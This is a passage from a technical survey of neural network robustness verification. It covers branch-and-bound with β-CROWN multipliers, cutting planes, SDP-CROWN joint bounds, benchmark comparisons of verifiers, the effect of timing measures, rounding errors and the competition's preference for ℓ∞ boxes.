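*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example on a small network, where the verifier gives false alarms at the root and in both of its cases. At the next level, the verifier proves two of the four cases, gives a false alarm in the third and finds a real counterexample in the fourth. The paper's method first visits the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which made verification up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gain came mainly from inputs that had a counterexample, since for a robust input the verifier has to finish every leaf, whatever the order.

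### Multipliers for the split constraints

Splitting a neuron makes its ReLU linear, but also restricts the inputs to one side of a hyperplane. Ordinary bound propagation uses the first fact and ignores the second. The two-neuron network shows what this costs. At the input (0.7, 0.2) with ε = 0.355, only the second neuron is unstable, and CROWN's bound of −0.002 just fails to prove robustness. Splitting on x₂ gives two cases:

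- For x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 1 − x₁ + x₂. Its minimum over the whole ball is 0.5 − 0.355·√2 ≈ −0.002.
- For x₂ < 0, the margin is 1 − x₁. Its minimum over the whole ball is 0.3 − 0.355 = −0.055.

Neither bound is positive, and no unstable neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove that the input is robust, although it is, with a true radius of 0.361. Each minimum lies outside its own branch. The first is at (0.95, −0.05), where x₂ is negative, and the second is at (1.055, 0.2), where x₂ is positive.

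β-CROWN, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds a term to the bound for every split neuron. For z ≥ 0 the term is −βz, and for z < 0 it is +βz, where the multiplier β can be any number from zero upwards. The term is never positive for inputs that belong to the case, so the bound remains sound there. For inputs on the wrong side the term is positive, which raises the bound at exactly the points that caused the trouble.

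In the first case, the function to minimise becomes 1 − x₁ + (1 − β)x₂. With β = 0.32, its minimum over the ball is

0.3 + 0.2·0.68 − 0.355·√(1 + 0.68²) ≈ 0.007.

In the second case, β = 0.68 leads to the same linear function and the same bound. Both cases now have positive bounds, so the input is robust. (α-CROWN can reach the same bound without a split, but with many neurons good slopes are often not enough.)

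In a deep network, the verifier adds these terms during the backward pass. At each layer with split neurons, it adds β or −β to their coefficients, then continues as before. It optimizes the multipliers and the slopes α together with a few gradient steps, and can process many cases at once on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that, in their ℓ∞ experiments, this made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than with a linear-programming solver.

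### Conditions for completeness on a ball

Each split removes one unstable neuron, so every path down the tree ends after finitely many splits. Once no unstable neurons are left, the margin in each case is a linear function on the part of the ball that satisfies the split constraints, so minimizing it there is a convex problem. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the exact minimum or comes arbitrarily close to it. Wang and colleagues write that their method also supports other ℓp norms, and this argument does not require the input region to be a box.

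Even after every neuron is split, completeness under ℓ2 requires the multipliers to come close enough to their best values, which a few gradient steps don't guarantee. A verifier could instead pass a fully split case to an exact solver, which takes more computation for a ball than for a box. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, bounds that only approach it from below never determine whether the network is robust.

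The verifier has to recognise combinations of splits that contain no inputs, and it can also use multipliers to do this. Suppose a case requires x₂ < 0, but x₂ is at least 0.1 everywhere on the ball. The term βx₂ then raises the bound by at least 0.1β, so a large enough β makes the bound positive and closes the case. Wang and colleagues note that without multipliers, bound propagation misses many of these empty cases and is incomplete unless the verifier runs slow extra checks.

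All of this assumes unlimited time. If the verifier stops early, the lowest bound among its unfinished cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

### How a loose bound multiplies the leaves

The function f(x) = −Σ ReLU(xᵢ) on the unit ball around the origin shows how much work a loose bound can cause. With two neurons, its true minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.41. Suppose the verifier has to prove that f stays above −1.5. With separate upper lines for each neuron, it computes these bounds:

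| Case | Bound | Above −1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | −1 − √½ ≈ −1.71 | no |
| x₁ < 0 | −½ − ½ = −1 | yes |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | −½ − √1.25 ≈ −1.62 | no |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 | −1 | yes |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −√2 ≈ −1.41 | yes |

The proof takes five bound computations. SDP-CROWN's joint bound, which uses the ball directly, gives −√2 for the whole ball and needs only one.

With a hundred neurons, the difference is no longer a matter of a few extra steps. Take a case in which the verifier has fixed some neurons as active and others as inactive, and let a be the number of active neurons and k the number it has not split. Each active neuron contributes −xᵢ to the linear bound, each unsplit neuron −(xᵢ + 1)/2, and each inactive neuron nothing. The coefficients form a vector of length √(a + k/4), so the minimum over the ball is

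−k/2 − √(a + k/4).

Multipliers can't raise this value, because the minimum lies at a point that already satisfies the constraints, with the active neurons positive and the inactive ones zero. The splits don't narrow the intervals of the other neurons either, because any remaining xᵢ can still reach 1 or −1 when all other coordinates are zero.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that f stays above −15, which is true because its minimum is −10. For a given k, the bound is highest when every split neuron is inactive (a = 0). The condition is then (k + √k)/2 < 15, or k + √k < 30. At k = 25 the left side is exactly 30, so k can be at most 24. Every leaf must therefore have at least 76 split neurons, so the binary tree has at least 2⁷⁶ leaves, or about 7.6 × 10²². Computing one bound per leaf would take more than two million years at a billion bounds per second. The joint bound is −10 at the root,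 which completes the proof without a split.

The real tree would be even larger, since cases with active neurons need more splits. If all the split neurons are active, at most 10 neurons can remain unsplit. The neurons here are interchangeable, so choosing carefully which to split wouldn't help, even with the two rules Wang and colleagues tested for estimating which split will improve the bound most. None of the cases is empty, because the ball contains points with every combination of signs.

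The number of leaves depends on how far the bound has to rise. Each split raises it by about half a point, so getting from −55 to −15 takes about 80 splits on a typical path. To prove only that f stays above −50, some paths need no more than 10 splits, and the minimum number of leaves drops from 2⁷⁶ to 1,024. Branching works well when the first bound is already close to what the proof requires, which is more likely for small balls with few unstable neurons.

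### Cutting planes

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation itself by adding constraints that cover several neurons. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that excludes some solutions of the relaxed problem but no solution of the exact problem. GCP-CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, accepts cuts that involve neurons from any number of layers. These cuts can combine the neurons' values before and after the ReLU with binary variables that indicate whether each neuron is active. The method gives each cut its own multiplier and includes that multiplier in the backward pass, much as β-CROWN does with splits.

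In the hundred-neuron example, a single cut would be enough. If yᵢ is the output of neuron i, then

Σ yᵢ ≤ 10

holds everywhere on the unit ball. With a multiplier of 1, the bound becomes −Σ yᵢ + (Σ yᵢ − 10) = −10, which is the true minimum. The 2⁷⁶ leaves disappear.

Such a cut is hard to find. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which runs on CPUs with its own branching switched off while the GPU works through the tree. Zhang and colleagues chose this design after seeing fast verifiers time out on cases that a mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. Their method was the first to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average. But they worked with ℓ∞ boxes. The cut above is false on the unit box, where all hundred outputs can equal 1 at once, so a solver given only the enclosing box can't produce it.

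BICCOS, introduced by Duo Zhou and co-workers in 2024, also derives cuts from the branch-and-bound tree. Once the verifier has proved the case in which two neurons are both active, it can add the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, where a₁ and a₂ are their binary variables. The cut excludes that combination from the rest of the tree.

For their 2025 experiments, Chiu and colleagues added the ℓ2 constraint to the mixed-integer problem so that GCP-CROWN and BICCOS would generate cuts for the ℓ2 ball. In 2026, they left out GCP-CROWN because, they write, it can't generate proper cuts for ℓ2. They kept BICCOS, although they had described it in the earlier paper as relying on the same kind of solver. They don't explain in either paper how the 2025 adjustment fits with the 2026 objection.

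### Branching with separate bounds for each neuron

In the 2025 experiments, each branching verifier had 300 seconds per image on the nine networks retrained to have small spectral norms. SDP-CROWN ran without branching. The table shows verified accuracy and average time.

| Network | β-CROWN | BICCOS | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 36% (302 s) | 38% (198 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
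| MNIST ConvSmall | 16% (257 s) | 17% (265 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0% (307 s) | 0% (304 s) | 0% (309 s) | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 20% (201 s) | 20% (224 s) | 20% (210 s) | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 3% (193 s) | 3% (302 s) | 3% (290 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 35.5% (63 s) | 36% (101 s) | 35.5% (96 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 17.5% (146 s) | 18% (220 s) | 18% (225 s) | 43.5% (9 s) |
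| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 30.5% (133 s) | 31.5% (133 s) | 31% (133 s) | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 5% (289 s) | 6% (282 s) | 6% (286 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

Branching was most useful on the MLP, the smallest network. α-CROWN had verified 1.5% of images there without splits, β-CROWN reached 36%, and cuts raised this to 41%. All three branching verifiers beat SDP-CROWN on this network, though they took at least 69 times as long. (β-CROWN's average of 302 seconds is hard to reconcile with its 36% verified accuracy, since every image it proved should have finished within the limit.)

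On the other eight networks, SDP-CROWN verified more images than any branching verifier. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, β-CROWN verified 5% of the images, twice as many as α-CROWN but far fewer than SDP-CROWN, and took 289 seconds per image. With unlimited time, β-CROWN would decide every image, including those SDP-CROWN can never decide, but under a five-minute limit the quality of the bound mattered much more than completeness.

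Cuts added at most 5 points to β-CROWN's results, and at most 1 point on any CIFAR-10 network. The experiment doesn't show whether good cuts for the ball are inherently hard to find or the solver was poorly suited to finding them.

For ℓ∞ robustness, Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN early and still obtained higher verified accuracy than a semidefinite-programming verifier, in about a thousandth of the time. For ℓ2 robustness, β-CROWN verified less than the much slower semidefinite verifier BM-Full, reaching 36% on the MLP compared with BM-Full's 53%.

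The 2026 paper repeated the β-CROWN runs on a newer graphics processor with half the time limit. Verified accuracy changed by at most 3 points on all nine networks. The difference in hardware prevents a clean comparison, but the similar results are consistent with a search in which the number of cases grows exponentially. If each further level of the tree doubles the work, doubling the time lets the search complete only about one more level.

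### Branching with joint bounds

Affine-image SDP-CROWN can replace the usual bounds inside the same branch-and-bound framework. Each new case starts from the multipliers of the case it came from, so a few optimisation steps are enough. Chiu and colleagues tested this combination with a limit of 150 seconds per image. The table shows the results for the five networks not trained for small norms.

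| Network | Attack upper bound | β-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | The same with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 98% | 29.5% (109 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small Adv | 98.5% | 2.5% (147 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 75.5% | 24% (105 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 12.5% (122 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) |
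| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 12.5% (118 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) |

On CNN-small NOR for MNIST, branching raised verified accuracy from 69% to 86.5% and took 2.6 times as long. On CNN-A-Adv, it raised verified accuracy from 39.5% to 49% and took twice as long. Across the five networks, the gain was between 4.5 and 17.5 percentage points. With branching, the verifier was also faster than β-CROWN on all five, because its better bounds meant that fewer images reached the time limit.

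On the nine retrained networks, branching raised verified accuracy by up to 5.5 points and brought it to within 2 points of the attack upper bound. On the MLP, branching reached a verified accuracy of 49.5% in 8 seconds per image, compared with GCP-CROWN's 41% in the earlier experiment. Omitting GCP-CROWN from the 2026 comparison therefore probably didn't change which method came first on that network.

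To save time, the combined verifier computes the slowest part of the joint bound only once. It keeps the multipliers λ, which describe the shape of the set, at the values it found for the root. A bound can therefore stay loose even after all the splits, so β-CROWN's completeness argument no longer applies automatically. In the two-neuron version of f, for example, λ = 0.71 gives the exact minimum at the root. When both neurons are inactive, f is zero everywhere, but the joint bound with the same λ is −0.35. Recomputing λ, or also using the ordinary linear bound, would remove the error in this case.

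A tighter bound without branching does not always verify more images than a looser bound with branching. On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN verified 9% of images and β-CROWN verified 12.5%. Chiu and colleagues report no results for the original SDP-CROWN with branching, so their headline gains of 27 to 63.5 percentage points over earlier methods combine the effects of the new bounds and branching. On CNN-small Adv, where the gain was largest, the new bounds alone accounted for 57.5 of the 63.5 points.

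## What the reported gaps in precision and speed measure

Reported speedups also combine several effects. On the smallest network tested by Fromherz and colleagues, GeoCert took about 900 times as long as FGP on the median image. That factor depends partly on the algorithms, but also on the hardware, the time limit, the network's training and the choice of rival tools.

### Graphics processors and processor cores

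Fromherz and colleagues ran every tool on one computer with a four-core CPU and a Tesla K80 GPU. FGP used the GPU, whereas GeoCert and the mixed-integer method use solvers that run on the CPU. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) explain that such comparisons are hard to make fair, partly because GPUs usually cost more to run. They add that a CPU verifier can check one image on each core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole device for a single image.

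Differences in hardware could account for part of the speed gap on this network, but probably not all of it. Four copies of GeoCert on four cores could process up to four times as many images in the same time, which would reduce the factor of 900 to about 230. The graphics card's effect on FGP is less clear because Fromherz and colleagues report no run without it. However, handling several regions at once made FGP at most twice as fast, and a network with 60 hidden neurons is probably too small to use a graphics card fully. Halving the factor again would still leave it above 100.

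Testing images one at a time also makes complete verifiers look slower than they need to be. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents a complete ℓ∞ verifier that checks small groups of images together if the network processes them in similar ways. Grouping the images made verifying a whole set 2.3 times faster on average and up to 4.1 times faster.

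In a larger ℓ∞ study, König and colleagues gave five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers an hour per problem. On ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, at least one CPU verifier solved 972 of the 2,500 problems, and at least one GPU verifier solved 2,364. Of the 1,392 additional solutions, 1,316 were counterexamples and 76 were proofs of robustness. On MNIST, the GPU verifiers proved 436 more inputs robust but found 41 fewer counterexamples. The conditions also favoured the GPU verifiers, which had no memory limit, while each CPU verifier had one core and 3 GB of memory.

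### Medians under a time limit

A median runtime describes a typical image and doesn't reflect how long the slowest ones take. On the smallest network, FGP had a median of 0.012 seconds but reached the two-minute limit on one image, so all 100 images together took at least 120 seconds. GeoCert's median was 10.99 seconds, so it took at most that long on each of the faster 50 images and at most 120 seconds on each of the others, for a total of at most 6,550 seconds. With this time limit, FGP therefore processed the whole set at most 55 times as fast as GeoCert, although GeoCert's median was about 900 times as long.

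The two measures differ even more on the network with three layers of 40 neurons. FGP was at least 18 times faster than GeoCert by median time, but at most 2.7 times faster by total time. FGP timed out on 37 images, so it spent at least 4,440 seconds on the set, while GeoCert spent at most 12,000.

Neither the median nor the total time shows what the speedup would be without a time limit. A longer limit would add time for both tools, and the results don't show which would need more. The median is more informative for someone who wants a quick answer on a typical image, but the total matters more when checking a whole test set. The speedup in total time was much smaller than two to three orders of magnitude.

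### Training and network size

Fromherz and colleagues state that they trained against changes much larger than ε so that more inputs would be verifiably robust. For the networks with maximum-margin regularisation, they aimed to keep activation and decision hyperplanes 2.5 (ten times ε) away from the training images.

This training helps any method that searches outwards from the input, including GeoCert, so it can't by itself explain why FGP was faster on the same network. It may have changed the size of the gap, though. On the regularised Fashion-MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons, GeoCert's median running time was about 2,200 times FGP's, compared with 450 to 900 times on the two MNIST networks where GeoCert's median stayed below the time limit. The datasets and network sizes also differ, so the training may not be the cause of the larger gap.

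Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that complete verifiers take longer on deeper networks, while approximate verifiers usually lose precision as the depth or ε grows. Tests on small networks therefore tend to make complete verifiers look faster, and approximate ones more precise, than they would be on larger networks. Larger networks would be more representative, but complete verifiers often can't finish on them, so the true number of robust inputs is unknown.

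### A faster complete verifier for the box

The choice of tools to compare with FGP matters more than any of these conditions. For ℓ2, Fromherz and colleagues could compare FGP only with GeoCert and the mixed-integer method. For ℓ∞, they could also include ERAN, whose complete mode calls a constraint solver only when its linear bounds fail. The table shows the results for 100 images per network at ε = 0.01, with the same two-minute limit. An asterisk marks networks trained with maximum-margin regularisation, and the others were trained adversarially.

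| Hidden layers | FGP: robust / not robust / unknown / time-out | FGP median | ERAN: robust / not robust | ERAN median | GeoCert median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 94 / 0 / 6 / 0 | 0.004 s | 95 / 5 | 0.017 s | 0.360 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 | 95 / 0 / 4 / 1 | 0.016 s | 97 / 3 | 0.054 s | 0.988 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 84 / 4 / 8 / 4 | 0.021 s | 92 / 8 | 0.080 s | 2.799 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 91 / 2 / 5 / 2 | 0.094 s | 96 / 4 | 0.040 s | 2.843 s |
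| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 100* | 85 / 7 / 8 / 0 | 0.012 s | 91 / 9 | 0.982 s | 0.750 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 × 100* | 92 / 1 / 7 / 0 | 0.021 s | 94 / 6 | 2.104 s | 1.308 s |

ERAN decided all 600 cases. On the adversarially trained networks, its median runtime was at most 4.3 times FGP's, and on the widest of them it was more than twice as fast as FGP. FGP was much faster than ERAN only on the two regularised networks, by factors of about 80 and 100. GeoCert was between 30 and 133 times slower than FGP on every network.

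A complete verifier therefore doesn't have to be orders of magnitude slower than an approximate one on a typical image. ERAN's low median times suggest that the linear bounds alone settled most of the easy images and that only the rest needed the slow solver. No version of ERAN could do this for ℓ2, so FGP's advantage there came partly from the lack of a comparable complete tool. Complete verifiers also differ greatly from one another. In König and colleagues' tests on ReLU networks, nnenum solved 1,754 MNIST problems but only 76 CIFAR-10 problems, while Neurify solved 871 and 915, respectively.

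Because ERAN decided every case, the table also shows FGP's exact precision. FGP proved robustness for 541 of the 565 robust inputs, or 96%. It was much worse at recognising non-robust inputs, finding adversarial examples for only 14 of 35.

Fromherz and colleagues attribute this weakness to the projection. A hyperplane has exactly one point nearest to the input in ℓ2, but it can have many in ℓ∞. For example, every point on the line x₁ = 1 with x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 from (0.6, 0.5). FGP picks one nearest point, which may not be adversarial even if another is.

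### Equal volume in 784 dimensions

Fromherz and colleagues meant the box of half-width 0.01 to match the volume of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25, but it is far smaller. A box of half-width h has the volume (2h)ⁿ, and a ball of radius r has the volume πⁿᐟ²·rⁿ/Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial function and Γ(n/2 + 1) equals (n/2)! for even n. Setting the volumes equal gives

h = (r/2)·√π / Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n).

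For large n, this is close to r·√(πe/(2n)). With n = 784 and r = 0.25, the exact formula gives h ≈ 0.0184. The box in the experiment has a half-width of 0.01. Because a box's volume is proportional to the 784th power of its half-width, this box has a smaller volume than the ball by a factor of about 10²⁰⁷.

The largest cube that fits inside the ball has a half-width of 0.25/28 ≈ 0.0089. The test box is 12% wider, with corners 0.28 from the centre. A random point in the box is about 0.16 from the centre, so almost the whole box lies inside the ball. An input that is robust at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 will therefore usually be robust on the box. The ball also contains many inputs outside the box that could be adversarial.

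The verdicts are consistent with this. Across the four MNIST networks, the complete verifiers found 20 of 400 images non-robust on the box, while at least 45 of 400 were non-robust on the ball.

Even a correct volume calculation would not make the tasks equally hard, because adversarial examples aren't spread evenly through space. It would be fairer to choose both values of ε so that the same share of images is non-robust, or to search for the exact radius in both norms, as Jordan and colleagues did.

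### One exact method in both norms

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, also timed the same exact methods under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. In a binarized network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden neuron is on or off. Verification becomes an integer program whose constraints are all linear for an ℓ∞ box, while an ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint.

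Their plain method gives this program directly to a solver. An improved version first goes through the network layer by layer, fixing every neuron it can prove never switches. A further version adds inequalities that rule out certain combinations of two neurons' states. The table gives average times (geometric means) for a network with 200, 100 and 100 hidden neurons, tested on ten MNIST images at several radii. Runs that reached the one-hour limit count as one hour.

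| Norm | Problems | Plain | With fixed neurons | With fixed neurons and pair inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 49 | 98.6 s | 100.6 s | 44.9 s |
| ℓ2, problems tried by all methods | 22 | 1,215.6 s | 9.3 s | 10.3 s |
| ℓ2, problems tried by the two improved methods | 49 | – | 66.3 s | 41.5 s |

The plain method took twelve times as long for ℓ2 as for ℓ∞, but with both improvements the times were almost equal. This comparison across norms is weak evidence because Kim and Luedtke chose the radii separately for each method and norm. They raised ε after a successful proof and lowered it after a failure, to find problems that were hard but potentially solvable, which tends to make difficulty similar across norms.

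The comparison within ℓ2 is much stronger because it uses the same 22 problems, solver and computer. Fixing neurons made exact verification 130 times faster, and the true factor is probably larger because the plain method solved only 12 of the problems within the hour. The formulation of an exact problem can therefore slow verification by two orders of magnitude, even though the method stays complete.

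For ℓ∞, fixing neurons saved no time. A likely reason is that a solver can compute each neuron's range on a box from the limits on the individual pixels. On a ball, those limits describe only the enclosing box. If a neuron has 784 weights of ±1, its weighted sum can change by at most 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 on a ball of radius 0.3, but by up to 0.3 × 784 ≈ 235 on the enclosing box. A solver that uses the box will therefore treat as undecided many neurons that can't switch on the ball.

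Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method also replaces the ball with the box in its interval arithmetic, so exact first-layer ranges for the ball might speed it up considerably. Kim and Luedtke's experiment doesn't prove this, because ReLU neurons have continuous outputs and need different constraints.

### An attack can miss adversarial examples

When no complete verifier finishes, papers measure a verifier's precision against the upper bound found by an attack. A weak attack gives a higher bound, which makes the verifier look less precise than it is.

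Fromherz and colleagues ran a gradient attack of 1,000 steps on the correctly classified images that every verifier had left undecided. Each step moves the input in a direction that lowers the margin, then returns the input to the ball if it has left. Such an attack can fail, for example on the two-neuron network with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). At (−1, −2) both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves, although the ball of radius 2.5 around that point contains adversarial examples such as (1.2, −2). Starting from several random points often helps but does not guarantee that the attack finds an adversarial example when one exists.

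Dividing verified accuracy by the attack upper bound gives only a lower limit on precision. For the MNIST network with three layers of 40 neurons, FGP's ℓ2 verified accuracy was 0.51 and the attack upper bound was 0.89, so FGP proved robustness for at least 57% of the correctly classified robust images, and possibly for all of them.

### Rounding errors

The soundness proofs for these verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, between 2²³ and 2²⁴, single precision, a common number format for neural networks, can represent only whole numbers.

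Suppose class A has a constant score of 0.75, and class B has the score ReLU(x₁ + 2²³) − 2²³. In exact arithmetic, the second score equals x₁ for every pixel value from 0 to 1. At x₁ = 0.4, the network predicts A, and its ℓ2 robustness radius is 0.35. In single precision, the sum x₁ + 2²³ rounds to a whole number, so when x₁ exceeds 0.5, the score of B jumps from 0 to 1 and the program predicts B. The program's radius is therefore only 0.1, although a proof of 0.35 is correct for the network in exact arithmetic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large bias, but someone who wanted a flawed network to pass verification could add one.

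The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce rounding errors. FGP skips a region if the distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ to its hyperplane is greater than ε. Adding 784 products one after another in single precision can cause an error of up to about 784 × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. If every weight is 1 and the pixels average 0.5, the bound is 0.018 for w·x, or 0.0007 for the distance. A hyperplane at a distance of 0.2495 could then appear to lie outside a ball of radius 0.25, and FGP might skip a region that contains an adversarial example.

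Rounding errors usually mostly cancel, making the actual error much smaller than the worst case. A verifier can also guard against the worst case by searching slightly beyond ε, which means checking a few more regions. Errors of this size affect only inputs close to the limit and can't explain differences of tens of percentage points in verified accuracy. But without this safeguard, a "robust" verdict doesn't prove that the program that actually runs is robust.

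### A competition built around boxes

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has shaped how developers test their tools. Its 2022 edition had 12 problem sets, six of them on the local robustness of image classifiers. König and colleagues note that one of these six concerned gradual changes in brightness across an image, which the set's designers had reduced to a standard ℓ∞ problem.

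The competition's usual input format, VNN-LIB, defines the allowed inputs as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, whereas a ball needs a quadratic constraint. König and colleagues argue that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness problems. Adding layers in front of a network does allow many other input sets, but ReLU layers turn a box into a finite collection of polytopes, so they can only approximate a ball.

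Developers see the competition problems in advance and can tune their tools to them, so better bounds on a ball don't improve a tool's ranking. The competition probably helped maintain the preference for ℓ∞, but the preference predates it. Reluplex already worked only with boxes in 2017, three years before the competition began. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of work on local robustness dealt with ℓ∞. König and colleagues limited their study of 79 networks to this norm, partly because many verifiers support it without modification.

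Work on binarized networks also favours ℓ∞. Kim and Luedtke list four papers that verify such networks with satisfiability solvers, all for ℓ∞. Much of the ℓ2 evidence thus compares methods designed for ℓ2 with tools that their developers had optimised for ℓ∞.
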